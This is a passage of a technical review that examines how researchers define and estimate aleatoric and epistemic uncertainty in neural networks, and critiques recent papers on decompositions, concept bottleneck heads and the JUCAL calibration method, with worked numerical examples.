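- If it means distance from the training data, the example does not settle it. The answer depends on how many training images resemble this one.

Kirchhof and colleagues attribute the second answer to the properties that Wimmer and colleagues proposed. This overstates what Wimmer and colleagues claimed. They argued only that epistemic uncertainty should be lower in this case than under complete ignorance. They also wanted it to rise as the possible probabilities spread out, and 0 and 1 are as far apart as probabilities can be.

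The first two definitions conflict, but they are useful for different purposes. If the only possibilities left are probabilities of 0 and 1, and both are equally plausible, the next label provides one bit of information and shows which is correct. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the next label provides only 0.28 bits, and many more labels are needed. Disagreement is therefore the better guide to which image to label next, and the number of plausible models to how much labelling remains.

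Researchers disagree about whether aleatoric uncertainty includes errors caused by the choice of model. In the earlier example, every member of an ensemble placed a pedestrian 0.5 m too far away, and the sensor noise was 0.2 m. Suppose that no setting of the network's weights could remove the 0.5 m error. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model of the chosen type, which gives 0.54 m. Others count only the spread in the data, which gives 0.2 m, and treat the rest as epistemic because a better type of model would remove it. Jiménez and colleagues, who want to keep the division, take the second view.

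Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) reply in *JUCAL* that this conflict disappears if the network is flexible enough, because a large enough network can approximate almost any relation. But a network that can represent a relation may still fail to learn it, as happened in Seitzer and colleagues' experiment with the sine curve.

Kirchhof and colleagues suggest keeping "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as loose terms, always followed by a statement of what exactly is meant. They suggest that researchers start from a task, such as deciding when to abstain, and choose the estimate that does best at it, rather than look for a true value of each kind of uncertainty. They also recommend listing the sources of uncertainty that someone could act on, and cite a list of eleven such sources for language tasks. For a car, the list might include glare, a dirty lens, an obstacle in front of the object, inconsistent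 labelling rules and a missing class.

This is good advice for evaluating a system, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Deciding between a new picture and a human reviewer is itself a task, and the right choice depends on why the network is uncertain. An estimate built for that task would have to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty very similar to the original ones. A list of sources also covers only the problems that someone has thought of, but many people want an epistemic estimate to warn them about problems no one has thought of.

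### More than two quantities

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, which appeared at a major conference in 2025, Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two words cannot cover all the quantities that researchers have in mind. They find four behind "aleatoric":

- the uncertainty that would remain in the prediction after unlimited training data
- the spread in the training data
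- the spread in the data used for evaluation
- the average entropy of the current ensemble members

They find three behind "epistemic":

- the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring
- the uncertainty about the network's weights
- the mutual information

The spread in the labels can differ widely between training and test data. When a network is trained on clear daytime images and tested at night, the training labels have little spread but the test labels may have a lot. Uncertainty about the weights can also be high when the predictions are settled, because different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two units together with their connections changes the weights but not the prediction.

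As an alternative, Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the decision that someone has to make. Let $z$ be the unknown quantity, $p_n(z)$ the prediction after $n$ training examples, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. The uncertainty is the loss that we expect from the best available action, $a_n^*$:

$$
h[p_n] = \mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}\left[\ell(a_n^*, z)\right]
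$$

As Alamri and colleagues describe, squared loss leads to variance as the measure of uncertainty, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. Other decisions lead to other measures. Suppose that braking unnecessarily has a loss of 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian has a loss of 20. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5 in one image and 0.05 in another, braking is the best action in both cases, with expected losses of 0.5 and 0.95. The first image is more than three times as uncertain as the second when measured by entropy (1 bit compared with 0.29), but the second is almost twice as uncertain as the first when measured by expected loss.

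Reducibility is then the expected fall in this uncertainty after $m$ more training examples:

$$
\mathrm{EUR}(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,h[p_n] - h[p_{n+m}]\,\right]
$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy for collecting data, such as driving only by day or only in one country, and the expectation is over the data that this policy would produce. As $m$ goes to infinity, the formula again divides uncertainty into a reducible and an irreducible part, but the division now depends on a stated loss, learning method and source of data. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues advise focusing less on this limit and more on what a realistic amount of data would achieve. An engineer could check such a forecast by collecting 10,000 labelled night images and measuring the improvement.

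### Reducible by which data?

Young arrives at a similar dependence by proving that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual measure. The definition is that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training data, and the measure is mutual information. Suppose one unknown fact determines the correct label for a certain vehicle, and no such vehicle drives where the fleet collects its images. Someone who knew the fact would have no uncertainty, so by the measure the full bit of uncertainty is epistemic. But no number of images from this fleet will reduce it, so by the definition it is not epistemic. A single labelled image of such a vehicle from another country would remove it.

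Uncertainty can also remain when the vehicle is rare rather than absent. If it appears in one image in a million and the fleet collects 100,000 images, there is a 90% chance that none of them shows it, which leaves 0.9 bits of uncertainty on average.

Young therefore proposes three kinds of uncertainty instead of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove. Separating the second and third kinds is useful for perception because a warning about unfamiliar vehicles concerns the third, while experiments that vary the size of one training set, like Kendall and Gal's, mostly test the second.

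Another of Young's examples challenges the division more strongly. One of two unrelated coin flips is the label, the other is a hidden fact, and a sensor reports only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing the hidden fact would not help to predict the label, so the measure counts the whole bit of uncertainty about the label as aleatoric. After the reading, knowing the hidden fact would reveal the label, so the measure counts the same bit as epistemic. The reading on its own gives no information about the label, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and only its classification changes.

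### Mutual information as an estimate

Even with a fixed source of data and a suitable model, mutual information can be a poor guide to how much uncertainty more data will remove. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value. Before the first toss, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses would remove the full bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin always lands heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits is an average over all possible biases, and the reduction for a particular coin can differ greatly from it.

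The error can persist after the model has seen some data. After ten heads in a row, the total uncertainty is 0.41 bits and the mutual information is 0.05 bits. If the coin always lands heads, all 0.41 bits are reducible, so the mutual information is only about an eighth of the reducible uncertainty.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this with simple models for which they could compute the exact result, using between 1 and 1,000 observations. The estimation errors were large with few observations and shrank as the data accumulated. They suggest that such errors may partly explain the entanglement reported by Mucsányi and colleagues. If so, limited training data would make the estimates inaccurate even if the two targets were well defined.

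Mutual information still works well for choosing which images to label. In some of the setups they studied, selecting data by mutual information gave more accurate models, even though total entropy was a better estimate of the long-run reduction. Their explanation is that labelling proceeds one step at a time, and mutual information is a better estimate of what the next label will reveal about the weights. Its success in active learning is therefore weak evidence that it measures everything the network has yet to learn.

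### The division as a convention

Many researchers accept that the labels depend on the model but still use them. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the features and the type of model, and *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) adds the task to that list. Alamri and colleagues report that others defend the division more firmly and blame its problems on the current mathematics.

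Heiss and colleagues suggest a practical way to pin the convention down, which is to define each kind by what reduces it:

| Change | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More training examples | Falls | No effect |
| Better modelling assumptions | Falls | No effect |
| More measured features | Usually rises | Falls or stays the same on average |
| Less noise | Falls | Falls strongly |

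The second camera example is consistent with these definitions. The camera adds a feature, which should reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but it may increase epistemic uncertainty because the network now has to learn how to match two images.

The table describes averages, and a single case can change in the opposite direction. Suppose a certain dark shape is a pedestrian in 95% of scenes, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. A thermal camera shows the shape as warm in 90% of scenes, and in those scenes it is always a pedestrian. In the other 10%, the shape is cold and has a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. With the camera, the average entropy falls to 0.1 bits, but the entropy for a cold shape rises to 1 bit.

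The last row of the table agrees with the earlier example of 100 coin tosses, in which the bias of the noisier coin was also less certain. Therefore, even correct estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can't always be fully independent.

If the division is treated as a convention, engineers can test claims based on it, provided that the input, model type and data source are stated. Papers on perception often omit at least one of these. "Sensor noise" and "unfamiliar object" sound like causes in the world, so readers may interpret them as causes.

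### Training the two estimates on different signals

Other researchers keep the division and change the estimators. The entropy decomposition computes both estimates from the same predicted probabilities, which may cause some of the entanglement. Two papers from 2026 avoid this shared source by training separate parts of a network on separate signals.

Both papers use a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts attributes that people can understand, then computes its answer from them. For a restaurant review, the attributes might be whether the food and the service were good. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) attaches five small predictors, called heads, to a pretrained language model whose weights stay fixed. The heads differ in size and dropout rate, and the variance between their predictions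 is the epistemic estimate. "Credal" refers to giving each attribute a range of probabilities, from the lowest head's prediction to the highest. A further output, trained on annotator disagreement, provides the aleatoric estimate.

On restaurant reviews, this aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. Removing the extra output lowered this correlation to 0.356 but barely changed the correlation between the epistemic estimate and prediction errors, which went from 0.287 to 0.285. Training the output with a loss for predicted variance, without annotator labels, gave an aleatoric correlation of 0.523. The result with labels is unsurprising, since the network learned to predict the same kind of quantity that the test measures.

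That quantity also may not be what people mean by aleatoric uncertainty. It is the share of annotators who marked an attribute as "unknown", which was the label in about half of all cases. Many of these reviews probably do not mention the attribute. The one-word review "Disappointing." received a high aleatoric estimate, but it is plainly negative. Among reviews with a low epistemic estimate, the model was right 86% of the time when the aleatoric estimate was high and 79% when it was low. If the aleatoric estimate measured ambiguity in the final answer, accuracy should have been lower when the estimate was high.

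The researchers also replaced the most uncertain attributes with the correct ones. Choosing them by the aleatoric estimate raised accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the epistemic estimate. A large gain would make sense, because correcting an attribute supplies missing information, as adding the second camera does. But the paper describes correcting the top five attributes, and this dataset has only four, so both methods should have corrected all of them.

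### What a low correlation shows

In the second paper, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, go further. They divide the pretrained model's features between heads that share no weights. One head learns to predict the size of the network's errors, which serves as the epistemic estimate. Another learns the entropy of the annotators' labels, which serves as the aleatoric estimate. Each has its own loss, so training one cannot change the other. These are the ranges of rank correlations over five text datasets:

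| Method | Between the two estimates | Epistemic estimate with errors | Aleatoric estimate with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard methods, including ensembles and dropout | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Other methods that use ranges of probabilities | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Structural separation | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.42 to 0.74 |

The correlation in the first column is the main result, but training penalized it directly. Without the penalty, it was between 0.12 and 0.23 in 24 runs on the restaurant reviews. That is still far below the correlations from the standard methods, so the separate heads account for most of the reduction.

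Like the low correlations reported for images, this alone does not show that either estimate is good. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that uncorrelated outputs can be uninformative, so they also report the other two columns.

The training signal for the epistemic estimate is a bigger problem. The head learns to predict the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which the paper calls reducible error. But part of this error is not reducible. Suppose a perfect network gives an attribute its true probability $p$, and the label comes from one annotator. The expected difference is then

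$$
p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)
$$

For $p = 0.5$ this is 0.5, and for $p = 0.9$ it is 0.18. The network has nothing left to learn in either case, yet its epistemic target is above zero and is highest for the most ambiguous input. The variance head in regression has the same problem because it also learns from the total error, but people call its output aleatoric.

An epistemic estimate should also fall as training data increase. As evidence that its estimate does, the paper reports that the epistemic head's training gradients were 6% smaller with all of the data than with a quarter of it. But gradient size is not the estimate itself, so this does not show that the estimate fell.

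The results on ambiguous questions are more convincing. On a set of questions with known answer distributions, the AUROC for detecting errors with the separately trained epistemic estimate fell from 0.76 on clear questions to 0.65 on highly ambiguous ones. For a standard ensemble, it fell from 0.73 to 0.53, close to chance.

### Calibrating the two together

JUCAL, the method that Heiss and colleagues propose, leaves the ensemble as it is and adjusts its outputs. Ordinary calibration uses one number to make all predictions more or less confident. JUCAL uses two. Let $f_m$ be the class scores from member $m$ and $\bar f$ their average. The adjusted prediction is

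$$
\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right)
$$

A larger $c_1$ makes every member less confident, which mainly raises the aleatoric estimate. A larger $c_2$ moves the members further apart, which mainly raises the epistemic estimate. The method uses the pair that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out data.

Suppose two ensemble members score a familiar shape at 2.1 and 2.3 for "pedestrian" relative to "sign", and an unfamiliar one at 0 and 4.4. The average probability of "pedestrian" is 0.90 for the familiar shape and 0.74 for the unfamiliar one. Setting $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$ keeps each shape's mean score and doubles the members' deviations from it, so the scores become 2.0 and 2.4 for the familiar shape and -2.2 and 6.6 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar shape's probability stays at 0.90, while the unfamiliar shape's falls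 to 0.55. Ordinary calibration could not lower the unfamiliar shape's probability without also changing the familiar shape's.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set. JUCAL improved the log-likelihood by up to 15% over the best existing calibration, and an ensemble of 5 often did better than an ordinary calibrated ensemble of 50. With the larger ensembles, the epistemic estimate was lower on all six tasks when the full training set was used instead of a tenth of it, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no consistent trend. Kendall and Gal reported the same behaviour for depth estimation, but the aleatoric estimates of de Jong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensembles did not behave this way.

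The method still can't detect errors that all the members share. If they all give the same score, $f_m = \bar f$ and $c_2$ has no effect. When that score is wrong, only a larger $c_1$ can make the prediction less confident, and the added uncertainty counts as aleatoric. The log-likelihood also depends only on the combined prediction, so choosing $c_1$ and $c_2$ by it favors good total uncertainty, whether or not the division is correct. And if the held-out data resemble the training data, they contain little information about how much the members should disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

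None of the three methods has results for object detection, segmentation or depth. Mukherjee and colleagues used only text in both papers, and Heiss and colleagues also used small image-classification datasets such as CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. JUCAL would be the easiest to transfer, since it needs only an existing ensemble and held-out labels. The separately trained heads would need data on annotator disagreement for each object, which the repeated votes on KITTI could supply for classes but not for box positions.
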